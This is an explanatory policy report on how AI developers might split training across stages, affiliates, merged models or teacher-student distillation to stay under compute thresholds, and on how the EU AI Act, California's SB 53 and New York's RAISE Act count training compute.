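# Splitting AI training across stages, affiliates or releases to stay under compute thresholds

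## What is a compute threshold, and how can training be split to stay under it?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set in law. When a developer uses more than that amount to train an AI model, the law presumes that the model is risky or places duties on the developer. The European Union, California and New York have enacted such thresholds. Each one applies to a total amount of computation. Training a large model takes months and runs through several stages. It often starts from an existing model, and more than one company may take part. If a rule counts only some of this work toward the total, a developer can arrange the work so that no counted part exceeds the threshold.

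### Counting the operations

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP measure the amount of work done, while FLOP per second measure a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens the amount of work to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, with no idle time, about 53,000 of these chips would need a week to reach 10^25 FLOP, the best-known legal threshold.

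Developers can estimate the total without watching any chips. For large language models of the ordinary "dense" kind, which use all their parameters on every token, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes in training. The six comes from the arithmetic of a single token. Making a prediction costs about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about four more. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

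6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

Another of its examples has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and its training compute is higher, at 1.3 × 10^23. So a small model can use more training compute than a much larger one.

Training can be split because compute in this formula is directly proportional to the number of tokens. Two half-length runs together use as much compute as one full-length run. For example, training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer stops after 10 trillion tokens, saves the parameters and resumes a month later, it has done two runs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each. With the same data and settings, the finished model is essentially the same as if the developer had never stopped.

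These totals are estimates. The Commission lets developers choose their own method, such as multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation, and it accepts an error margin of 30 per cent. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used slightly more than 10^25.

### The stages of training

Pre-training comes first and builds the model's general abilities by training it on a very large and varied body of data, usually to predict the next token. The result is a base model. Continued pre-training trains a finished base model further in the same way, typically on newer or more specialised text. Fine-tuning uses smaller sets of chosen examples to shape how the model answers or to fit it to a task. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour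 more likely. Each stage starts from the parameters the previous stage produced.

In 2024, the later stages of training used little compute compared with pre-training. Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. They also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training could raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

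*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre with the same main title, found that the link between pre-training compute and capability had since weakened. Developers now train models on data that other models generate, let models reason at length before answering, and use self-play methods from game-playing AI. They also update their models so often that it is hard to tell a new model from a modified old one, and applying a threshold that counts compute "per model" requires telling them apart.

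### Why legislators chose compute

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first working compute threshold in October 2023, at 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order, but by then the EU had adopted its own threshold. Heim and Koessler give several reasons for using training compute as the measure. It correlates with capability. Researchers have measured "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction errors fall steadily as training compute rises, and lower error tends to go with greater ability. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, because they have to plan any run that uses tens of thousands of chips. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without seeing the developer's code or data. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold can exclude small firms and universities. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the computing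 for a 10^26 run cost about $70 million and for a 10^25 run about $7 million.

They also called training compute difficult to circumvent, reasoning that a developer who uses less compute with the same algorithms gets a weaker and less worrying model. But a developer that splits its training uses just as much compute as before and reduces only the amount that the rule counts. The argument therefore holds only under a rule that adds all the pieces together.

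Heim and Koessler recommended a narrower count that covers only pre-training compute. They argued that scaling laws describe pre-training and that fine-tuning used too little compute to matter much. They added that companies fine-tune the same base model repeatedly, so measuring every version would be a heavy burden and would bring in many more firms. These points were reasonable in 2024, and the one about burden still is. But this count misses any compute a developer moves into later stages.

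Compute is generally treated as only a rough measure of a model's danger. Heim and Koessler call it a "very crude proxy" and would use it only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. The main effect of staying below a threshold is therefore to avoid that closer look.

### What crossing a line brings

Three lines matter most here:

- 10^23 FLOP in the EU. A developer that places a model above this line on the EU market, if the model can generate language or turn text into images or video, must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions.
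- 10^25 FLOP in the EU. The law presumes a "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure both the model and its hardware.
- 10^26 operations in California. Under the state's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, the developer comes under a regime of written safety frameworks and incident reports, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes as aimed chiefly at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

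New York also uses a threshold of 10^26 (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026). Illinois has a frontier AI law too (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

The EU's 10^25 threshold gives developers the clearest motive to stay under. A developer that releases a model openly and free of charge can skip much of the paperwork, but only if the model is below the threshold. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

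A model can fall below the EU's compute thresholds and still be subject to its rules. The 10^23 figure is only an indication, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. In California, by contrast, the 10^26 threshold is part of the definition of a "frontier model", so a model at or below it does not qualify.

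The further a model is over the threshold, the more its developer would have to split the training. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10^25, arguing that leading models use roughly 10^27 (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Even if a rule counted each run separately, a 10^27 model would need about a hundred runs to stay under 10^25. The invented model above, at 1.2 × 10^25, would need two.

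### What gets added together

Every compute threshold needs a unit of account, the thing whose total compute the law compares with the threshold. There are five obvious candidates.

| Unit of account | What goes into the sum | What stays out |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | One continuous job | Earlier and later runs on the same parameters |
| A model | All stages that shaped the model's parameters | Training of another model whose outputs taught this one |
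| A company | All training by one legal entity | Training by a sister company or a partner |
| A corporate group | Training by a company and its affiliates | Training by partners and contractors under separate ownership |
| A period of time | All training within, say, a year | Training before or after that year |

Counting compute over a wider unit can misclassify developers. Suppose a law added up everything a company trained in a year. A firm with ten unrelated models of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP each would reach 1.2 × 10^25, the same total as the invented model, without having built anything near the frontier. A developer that spent eighteen months training a single large model could stay under the threshold, because no one-year period would include all of its compute.

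A single law can apply its compute and revenue thresholds to different units. SB 53 counts compute for each model, but it counts revenue for the developer "together with their affiliates", as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) puts it, over the preceding calendar year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

A law that counts compute by model must also define how much of the model's earlier training to include. Cumulative accounting includes the latest stage and all earlier training the model builds on. Incremental accounting includes only the latest run or modification. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and a later round of training took 4 × 10^24. The cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU threshold, while the incremental total is 4 × 10^24, well under it.

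Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, but the EU and California thresholds are cumulative. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes California's threshold as covering the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, included an incremental rule, with a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to a California Assembly analysis, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have produced a new covered model.

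Under a strictly cumulative rule, a small firm that uses a trivial amount of compute to adapt somebody else's 10^25 FLOP model would, on paper, take on the duties of a frontier developer. Incremental accounting spares that firm, but a long series of modest training steps may then never reach the threshold, whatever their combined compute. The EU counts the original developer's compute cumulatively but applies a one-third rule to downstream modifiers, which are companies that further train a model first developed by another. A modifier becomes a provider in its own right only when it adds more than a third of the original model's training compute.

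These gaps give developers four ways to stay under a threshold. A developer can divide training into stages and count only some of them. It can use its compute to train a teacher model, then train the released model on the teacher's outputs. This method is called distillation, and the Commission's guidelines let a developer leave the teacher's training compute out of the count. A developer can also spread the work across affiliates or outside partners, or release a series of models, each a small modification of the one before.

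### Structuring, avoidance and ordinary engineering

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) defines compute structuring as splitting or modifying computing workloads to avoid regulation. The term comes from banking, where "structuring" means breaking a large transaction into smaller ones so that none triggers a report to the authorities.

That definition depends on the developer's purpose, which can't be determined from a count of operations. In the invented example of two runs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the developer may have stopped halfway to test the model, or because better data arrived in the autumn. Training in stages for such reasons is ordinary engineering. Developers did it before any threshold existed and would still do so without one.

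Now suppose the developer stopped because its lawyers noticed that the law counts each run separately. The developer tells the regulator exactly what it did. This is avoidance, and it is lawful unless the statute contains an anti-avoidance clause, a provision that disregards arrangements made to escape a rule.

Finally, suppose the law counts compute cumulatively, and the developer knows this but reports only the second run. This is evasion, because the developer has exceeded the threshold without disclosing it. In the EU, the Commission can still designate the model as a systemic risk and fine the developer for failing to notify.

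The computation was the same in all three cases. The developer's motive separates engineering from avoidance, and a regulator would have to prove it from plans and correspondence. Avoidance and evasion differ in what the law counts and in whether the developer reported it truthfully. A legislature can change what the law counts without proving anyone's motive. If it counts compute cumulatively instead of per run, a developer who planned the split can no longer use it to stay under the threshold, and one who merely paused for better data must also report the full 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

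## Do separate training stages count as one under existing laws?

EU and California law count separate training stages as one, provided that one company does all the training. Both add the compute used in later stages to that of the first, and New York's law will do the same from January 2027. A company therefore can't stay under these thresholds simply by dividing its training into stages. It is harder to decide whether some training counts, such as training that the developer calls an experiment or training that continues after the model is on sale.

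### Why the single run is the weakest unit

To pause training, a developer saves a checkpoint, a file with the model's current parameters. A full checkpoint also holds the optimiser's running averages, which influence the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and the run's position in the training data. A run that resumes from a full checkpoint, even months later, does practically the same arithmetic as an uninterrupted one. The two differ more if the developer had already shrunk the adjustments, as developers normally do towards the end of a run. The developer then has to enlarge them again before further training has much effect, which wastes some compute.

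Clusters of thousands of chips break down often, so developers routinely save checkpoints from which training can resume. If a law counted each uninterrupted run separately, a hardware fault could reset the compute count. A sensible regulator would reject that reading, but would then need another test for where one run ends and the next begins. Erben, Negele and colleagues expect that boundary to become even less clear as developers train continuously and in many stages.

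An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the unit:

| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 × 10^24 | 7 × 10^24 |
| Continued pre-training | 2 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |

If the law counts each run separately, the largest figure is 7 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. The model also stays below the threshold if the law counts only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024, because the two pre-training stages total 9 × 10^24. It exceeds the threshold, by 5 per cent, only if the law counts all the stages together.

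The more compute the later stages use, the more often this matters. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1 per cent of its pre-training. If that were typical, a law that ignored later stages would miss only models whose pre-training compute was within about 1 per cent of the threshold. But they also cite an estimate that the later stages of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about 20 per cent of its total compute. At that share, any model with more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training exceeds 10^25 in total. In the example, reinforcement learning makes up 14 per cent of the total.

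### The text of the AI Act

Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act bases the presumption of systemic risk on the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training", according to the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. "Its" refers to the model, and the paragraph does not use the words "run" or "stage", so it gives developers no basis for counting each stage separately. The presumption applies to a model trained with a total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP.

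According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, in the preamble to the Act, the "cumulative" total includes computation for activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The list doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but "such as" leaves it open to other activities, and developers use reinforcement learning to make models more capable. A recital helps courts interpret an article but creates no duty by itself.

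In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets "model" broadly because techniques such as merging make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. Under paragraph 23, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the "large pre-training run". It includes all later work on the model by the provider (here, the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) or by others on the provider's behalf. The continued pre-training and the reinforcement learning in the example therefore cannot restart the count at zero. If another company modifies the model on its own account, the one-third rule applies instead.

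### Which run is the "large" one?

The Commission gives no figure for "large". A footnote describes the large run as the foundational run, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it. If the developer in the example called its 7 × 10^24 FLOP run an experiment and claimed that the large run began with the continued pre-training, only 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP would fall inside the lifecycle.

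The footnote makes this hard to argue, since the bigger run built the general capabilities. Even if the argument succeeded, the relabelling would fail because paragraph 121 of the guidelines requires a developer that starts from existing weights (parameters) to include the compute used to produce them. The continued pre-training started from the weights of the supposed experiment, so the 7 × 10^24 still counts and the total is again 1.05 × 10^25. The same rule applies to pre-training with no dominant run, such as three phases of 3.5 × 10^24 each. Whichever phase the developer picks as the large one, the compute used to produce the earlier weights counts too.

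The developer has to estimate its total compute before the large run begins, so a later starting date means a later estimate.

Under paragraph 122, compute spent on experiments does not count if it improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". For example, a developer might train fifty small models to find a good mix of data, then discard them and use that mix to train the main model. Erben and colleagues recommended also excluding discarded branches of training, which they regard as contributing to the general advancement of the field.

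This exclusion can lead to similar efforts being counted differently. A firm that uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP on experiments and then 8 × 10^24 on a well-designed model has a count of 8 × 10^24. A rival that skips the experiments and uses 1.05 × 10^25 on a less well-designed model, which may be no better, has to notify the Commission. Counting the experiments would still be worse, because a lesson about data benefits every model the firm trains afterwards, and there is no principled way to divide the compute behind it among them. The exclusion also offers little to a developer who wants to split training, because using it means giving up the experimental weights.

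It is less clear whether failed stretches of the main run count, and the guidelines do not mention them. When training becomes unstable, developers often go back to an earlier checkpoint and try again with different settings. The Commission's general test is whether compute contributed to the model's capabilities, which would seem to exclude these stretches because the abandoned updates left nothing in the released model. If 6 × 10^23 FLOP of the pre-training in the example went into such a stretch, the total would drop to 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. A developer relying on this would need records of what it abandoned, because a tally of chip-hours includes the failed stretch.

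### Branches and merged models

Stages can also run in parallel. The developer could copy the model after pre-training, give one copy the 2 × 10^24 FLOP of continued pre-training and the other the 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, and then average the two sets of weights into a single model. Paragraph 121 also covers merging, and the total is still 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues get the same figure, since they would count the shared base once and add the compute unique to each branch.

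Erben and colleagues disagree with the Commission about models that a developer trains separately and then builds into a larger one. Their example is a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of several subnetworks and uses only some of them for each token. For one assembled from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, they recommend counting only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, rather than the total of 10^26. They argue that combining existing models mostly pools abilities those models already have. They concede that this could let a developer hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, and they would reconsider if evidence of that appeared.

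The Commission counts the compute used to train all the models whose weights are combined. Merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each therefore gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25, whereas counting only the highest figure would give 6 × 10^24. The Commission's rule probably overstates how capable some merged models are, but the provider of an overcounted model can contest the classification. Counting only the highest figure would encourage developers to train models separately and merge them to stay under a threshold, which the rules should discourage.

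The guidelines are less clear about branches that never rejoin. Suppose the developer releases the two copies as separate products, a general assistant trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a coding model trained with 8.5 × 10^24, both including the compute used for their shared base. Neither exceeds 10^25 FLOP on its own. Yet under paragraph 23 both copies are later development of the same base by the same provider, which makes them one "model" with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Annex A.1 of the guidelines, which covers what to count, supports treating them separately, because it counts compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the coding model gained nothing from the assistant's extra training. The annex seems the better guide here because compute is supposed to be a proxy for capability, and neither product has the capability that 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would produce.

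### What counts within a stage

Even when every stage counts, someone has to decide which operations belong to each stage. This is difficult for reinforcement learning, because generating the model's attempts can take far more compute than updating its parameters afterwards. According to figures from Erben and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate one move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it. Counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99 per cent of that compute.

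Suppose 1.2 × 10^24 of the 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the example went into attempts. Counting only the updates gives a total of 9.3 × 10^24, below the threshold, and adding the attempts raises it to 1.05 × 10^25, above it. Reinforcement-learning attempts fit two descriptions of what counts under the Commission's guidelines, though the guidelines do not mention them by name: the general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and for training data that a model generates and the developer keeps private, it expressly includes the samples the developer discards. Erben and colleagues would include self-play for a related reason: it produces training material tailored to the model's current state, with little value for training any other model.

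Developers need not count evaluations or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), since these only diagnose the model. They also need not count the training of reward models, which score the model's outputs, or calculations that chips repeat to save memory. The example exceeds the threshold by only 5 × 10^23 FLOP, so excluding the training of a fairly large reward model could bring the total below it.

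For the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission counts more narrowly, including only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Pre-training, continued pre-training and reinforcement learning all update the parameters, so splitting training into these stages also fails to avoid this threshold. However, the compute used to generate the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning may well be excluded.

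### The margin of error

An overshoot of 5 per cent is within the 30 per cent error margin that the Commission accepts, so an honest report of 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP would be consistent with a true total of 1.05 × 10^25. The provider must document its assumptions, so it cannot just pick the lowest number in the range, but two careful engineers could still reach estimates on opposite sides of the threshold.

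Erben and colleagues compared two estimates of training compute for each of 23 models, one based on the model's size and data and the other on chip-hours. The two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The researchers propose that developers report both and compare the geometric mean (the square root of the product) with the threshold. If the first estimate is 9 × 10^24 and the second is 1.26 × 10^25, the geometric mean is about 1.06 × 10^25, which puts the model over a threshold of 10^25.

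Erben and colleagues also proposed an exemption that would have let developers stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages, which cumulative accounting otherwise prevents. To reduce paperwork, developers could have left out operations that together made up less than 20 per cent of training compute, unless the regulator asked for them. In the example, the developer could have left out the reinforcement learning and counted 9 × 10^24 FLOP. In general, a developer could have trained to just under 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP and counted no more than 10^25. They argue, in effect, that thresholds separate models by factors of ten, so a 20 per cent difference is too small to matter. That is a fair point about models in general, but a developer that arranges its training around a threshold will be working within that 20 per cent. Annex A.1 contains no such exemption.

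### When the developer has to add it up

A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Under paragraph 31 of the Commission's guidelines, developers should estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run starts, because they allocate compute well in advance. If the developer in the example has planned all three stages, it expects to use 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and has to notify the Commission before it trains anything.

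If the developer has planned only the two pre-training stages, its estimate is 9 × 10^24 and it need not notify yet. It must keep tracking its actual and expected compute throughout the model's lifecycle. If it decides six months later to add the reinforcement learning, the two-week notification period starts when it can foresee crossing the threshold, which will normally be before the new stage begins. Deciding on stages one at a time can therefore delay notification by months, but it doesn't remove the duty to notify. A developer that intended the reinforcement learning all along and left it out of the estimate has misreported.

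The regulator probably loses little from the delay. Erben and colleagues favour early notice but admit that it has limited value for assessing risk, because the model does not exist yet. They would have developers give notice when they decide how to allocate compute, when training is complete and when the model is final.

Instead of rearranging its training, a provider that ends up slightly over the threshold can notify the Commission and argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission will consider benchmark results and how far the compute exceeds the threshold. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue in the meantime. The argument looks promising for a model trained with 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP if the leading models use roughly 10^27, about a hundred times as much.

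### Training after release

Recital 111 refers to work on a model's capabilities "prior to deployment". Suppose the developer releases its model after the continued pre-training, at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and does the reinforcement learning a month later. On a strict reading of the recital, the count stops at release, so the 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP used for reinforcement learning is excluded. The Commission's reading includes it, because paragraph 23 extends the lifecycle past release and paragraph 31 requires monitoring throughout the lifecycle.

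The Commission's reading does not bind anyone outside the Commission. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* will guide enforcement but are, by their own terms, not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. A company facing a fine could argue that the legislators chose the words "prior to deployment" in the recital and that the Commission cannot widen an Act by guidance. However, Article 51(2) is the operative provision, and it has no cut-off at release. The improved version also has its own deployment, and all of its training came before that. This second argument seems strong enough to reconcile the recital with the guidelines.

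The broad lifecycle can also delay a developer's obligations. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and paragraph 109 of the guidelines applies this deadline to those models throughout their lifecycle. A developer that keeps training an older model, even past 10^25 FLOP, therefore appears to keep the later deadline, which would not apply to a new model trained from scratch.

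The European Parliament and the Council amended the Act in May 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to the Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026). They left Article 51 unchanged, as the Commission's consolidated text, which marks the amended passages, shows. The page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 as the publication date and lists no revised version. The Commission could revise the guidelines much faster than the legislators could revise the Act. During the 2025 consultation, it suggested a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes, and a few months later it settled on 10^23.

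### California's SB 53

California's threshold is 10^26 operations. The example exceeds it when scaled up tenfold, to 7 × 10^25 operations of pre-training, 2 × 10^25 of continued pre-training and 1.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, a total of 1.05 × 10^26. Section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, sets the threshold for a frontier model in subdivision (i)(1). Under (i)(2), the total "shall include" compute for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." that the developer makes to a preceding foundation model.

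This wording expressly counts the pre-training and the reinforcement learning. It does not name continued pre-training, and without that stage the total is only 8.5 × 10^25, below the threshold. A developer would still have trouble excluding it. If the second stage simply continues the first, it is part of the original run. If it is a separate step, it would be hard to call immaterial, because it uses new data and adds 29 per cent to the original run's compute. The statute gives no figure for "material", so it is less clear whether smaller additions would count.

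The word "preceding" makes it less clear whether earlier compute counts when a developer starts from the weights of a narrow model. Under the same definitions, a foundation model is one that the developer trained on a broad data set and designed for general output, and that people can adapt to many tasks. If the narrow model does not meet this description, the later training does not modify a preceding *foundation* model, and the developer might argue that the narrow model's compute belongs to no original run either. But "shall include" introduces a minimum, not a complete list. The basic test is still how much computing power the developer used to train the model, and the narrow model's weights are part of what it trained. The EU's guidelines settle this point explicitly with their rule on existing weights, whereas in California a court would have to settle it.

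California's law is clearer than the EU's about training after release. It counts "any subsequent" reinforcement learning and does not mention deployment. It also counts planned compute, because it defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model and who has used "or intends to use" the required amount of compute. A developer that intends to carry out all three stages therefore qualifies when it begins the first. If it adds the reinforcement learning to its plans only after that, it qualifies later, much as in the EU.

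California has no equivalent of Annex A.1. Its definitions list no exclusions and give no method of measurement or margin of error. "Computing for" reinforcement learning would naturally cover the model's attempts as well as the updates, and perhaps the training of the reward model, which the EU leaves out. Two developers could read the same words and arrive at totals several per cent apart. This uncertainty matters more in California than in the EU, because California cannot designate a model that falls just short of the threshold.

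### New York's RAISE Act

New York reached the same rule in two steps. The legislature's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, along with models distilled from them. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, December 2025) listed 10^26 for both states but noted only for California that the figure includes fine-tuning. A developer could have argued that New York's threshold counted only the main training run.

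An amendment removed the basis for that argument. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains the same sentence as California's law about the original training run and later modifications. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the definition as nearly verbatim from California's. The amendment also dropped the cost test and the provision on distillation.

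The scaled-up example would also come to 1.05 × 10^26 in New York once the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act has the same gaps as California's text, but it creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement it. That office could write its own version of Annex A.1 and say how to treat failed runs or reward models without new legislation.

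### The federal order and the Commerce proposal

Subdivision (i)(1) of the California law takes its wording almost unchanged from the reporting threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110. The order had no equivalent of (i)(2). Its threshold did not mention fine-tuning or specify whether compute from several stages should be added together. On a broad reading, all three stages in the example count as training the model, so the total is 1.05 × 10^26. On a narrow reading, "trained" refers only to the main pre-training run, as it does in most published estimates, and the figure is 7 × 10^25. Both readings are reasonable, so a legislature has good reason to specify which one it intends.

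In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to set up regular reporting under the order. Companies would have had to report every quarter on any AI model "training run" of more than 10^26 operations that they were carrying out or planned to start within six months. The Bureau defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, and gave techniques from both pre-training and fine-tuning as examples.

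That definition may have worsened the ambiguity left by the order's silence, because it establishes that fine-tuning is training but not that it belongs to the same run as pre-training. If each stage is a process by which the model learns, then each is a separate run, and the example consists of three runs below 10^26 with nothing to report. The Bureau could have answered that the whole sequence is one process of learning, and it might have clarified this in a final version. It had not issued one when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction on which the proposal rested.

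### Which rules defeat splitting by stage

The table applies each rule to the worked example, assuming one company does all the training. The figures are ten times larger for the 10^26 thresholds and a hundred times smaller for the 10^23 threshold.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Total in the example | Does it defeat splitting by stage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2), 10^25 | In force | 1.05 × 10^25 | Yes; training after release rests on non-binding guidelines |
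| EU guidelines, general-purpose models, 10^23 | In use, not binding | 1.05 × 10^23, possibly less without reinforcement-learning attempts | Yes, for all compute that directly updates parameters |
| California, SB 53, 10^26 | In force | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes, including after release |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended, 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes, once in effect |
| New York, original RAISE Act, 10^26 | Replaced in March 2026 | 7 × 10^25 or 1.05 × 10^26 | Unclear |
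| Executive Order 14110, 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | 7 × 10^25 or 1.05 × 10^26 | Unclear |
| Commerce Department proposal, 10^26 | Never final | 7 × 10^25 for the largest run | Probably not |

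## What if the computing is spent on another model that teaches the released one?

Cumulative accounting adds up the compute that shaped one model's parameters. In distillation, a developer may spend much of the compute on a separate model, the teacher, whose outputs train the released model, the student. The EU's guidelines leave the teacher's training out of the student's total, and California's law very probably does too. How much a developer gains from this depends on whether the law separately covers a teacher used only inside the company.

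Developers mostly distil models to save money, because small models cost less to run. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that major AI companies do this routinely, giving the example of Google's Gemini Flash models, which Google distils from larger Gemini models. Using a teacher model is therefore no sign that a developer is trying to avoid a threshold.

### Where the compute goes

There are two common methods of distillation. In one, the teacher writes text, such as worked solutions or whole documents, and the student trains on this text, which is called synthetic data. In the other, both models process the same passage, and the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the one token that actually comes next.

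Either way, the developer uses compute to train the teacher, to run it and to train the student. Here is an invented example, using the usual approximations of six operations per parameter per token for training and two for running a model:

| Activity | Size of the job | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 1 trillion parameters, 33 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^26 |
| Running the teacher to write synthetic data | 20 trillion tokens, of which the developer keeps 5 trillion | 4 × 10^25 |
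| Training the student | 100 billion parameters, 33 trillion tokens | 2 × 10^25 |

The whole project takes 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and training the student accounts for about 8 per cent of it.

### Who owns the teacher, and how large is it?

In this example, the teacher exceeds every current threshold and the developer never releases it. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) call such a teacher "incognito" in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They add that this route depends heavily on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and whether they check for models kept inside a company.

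A teacher can also be below the threshold. A developer in the EU could train a teacher with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then a student with another 8 × 10^24. Neither would exceed the threshold of 10^25, although together they would use 1.6 × 10^25. This matters only if the student is better than the teacher, because a student that merely imitates its teacher leaves the developer with two models of a kind the threshold was never meant to cover. Students can do better, at least in reinforcement learning. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a 2018 experiment on "kickstarting", in which trained agents guide a new agent that can surpass them. With several specialist teachers, the new agent's final performance was 42 per cent better than that of an agent trained from scratch.

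Finally, the teacher may belong to another company. A team of six developed Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, by training it on the outputs of OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Such a team has not paid for the teacher's training and usually doesn't know how much compute it took. If the teacher is above a threshold, its owner may already have duties. American legislators have treated this case as a matter of national security. The *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that four U.S. senators introduced in August, targets foreign adversaries.

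### How much compute does a teacher save?

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing a model lets a developer match its capabilities with up to about ten times less compute. They draw on studies from 2018 to 2023:

| Model or method | Year | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Kickstarting (reinforcement learning) | 2018 | 9.6 times fewer training steps |
| DistilBERT | 2019 | Model 40 per cent smaller |
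| TinyBERT | 2019 | Model 7.5 times smaller |
| Reincarnation (reusing a trained agent to train a new one quickly) | 2022 | 10 to 15 times less compute to match the old agent, 2 to 5 times to surpass it |
| MiniLLM | 2023 | 60 per cent less compute |
| Orca | 2023 | 10 times less compute than ChatGPT |
| MiniMA | 2023 | 50 times less compute |

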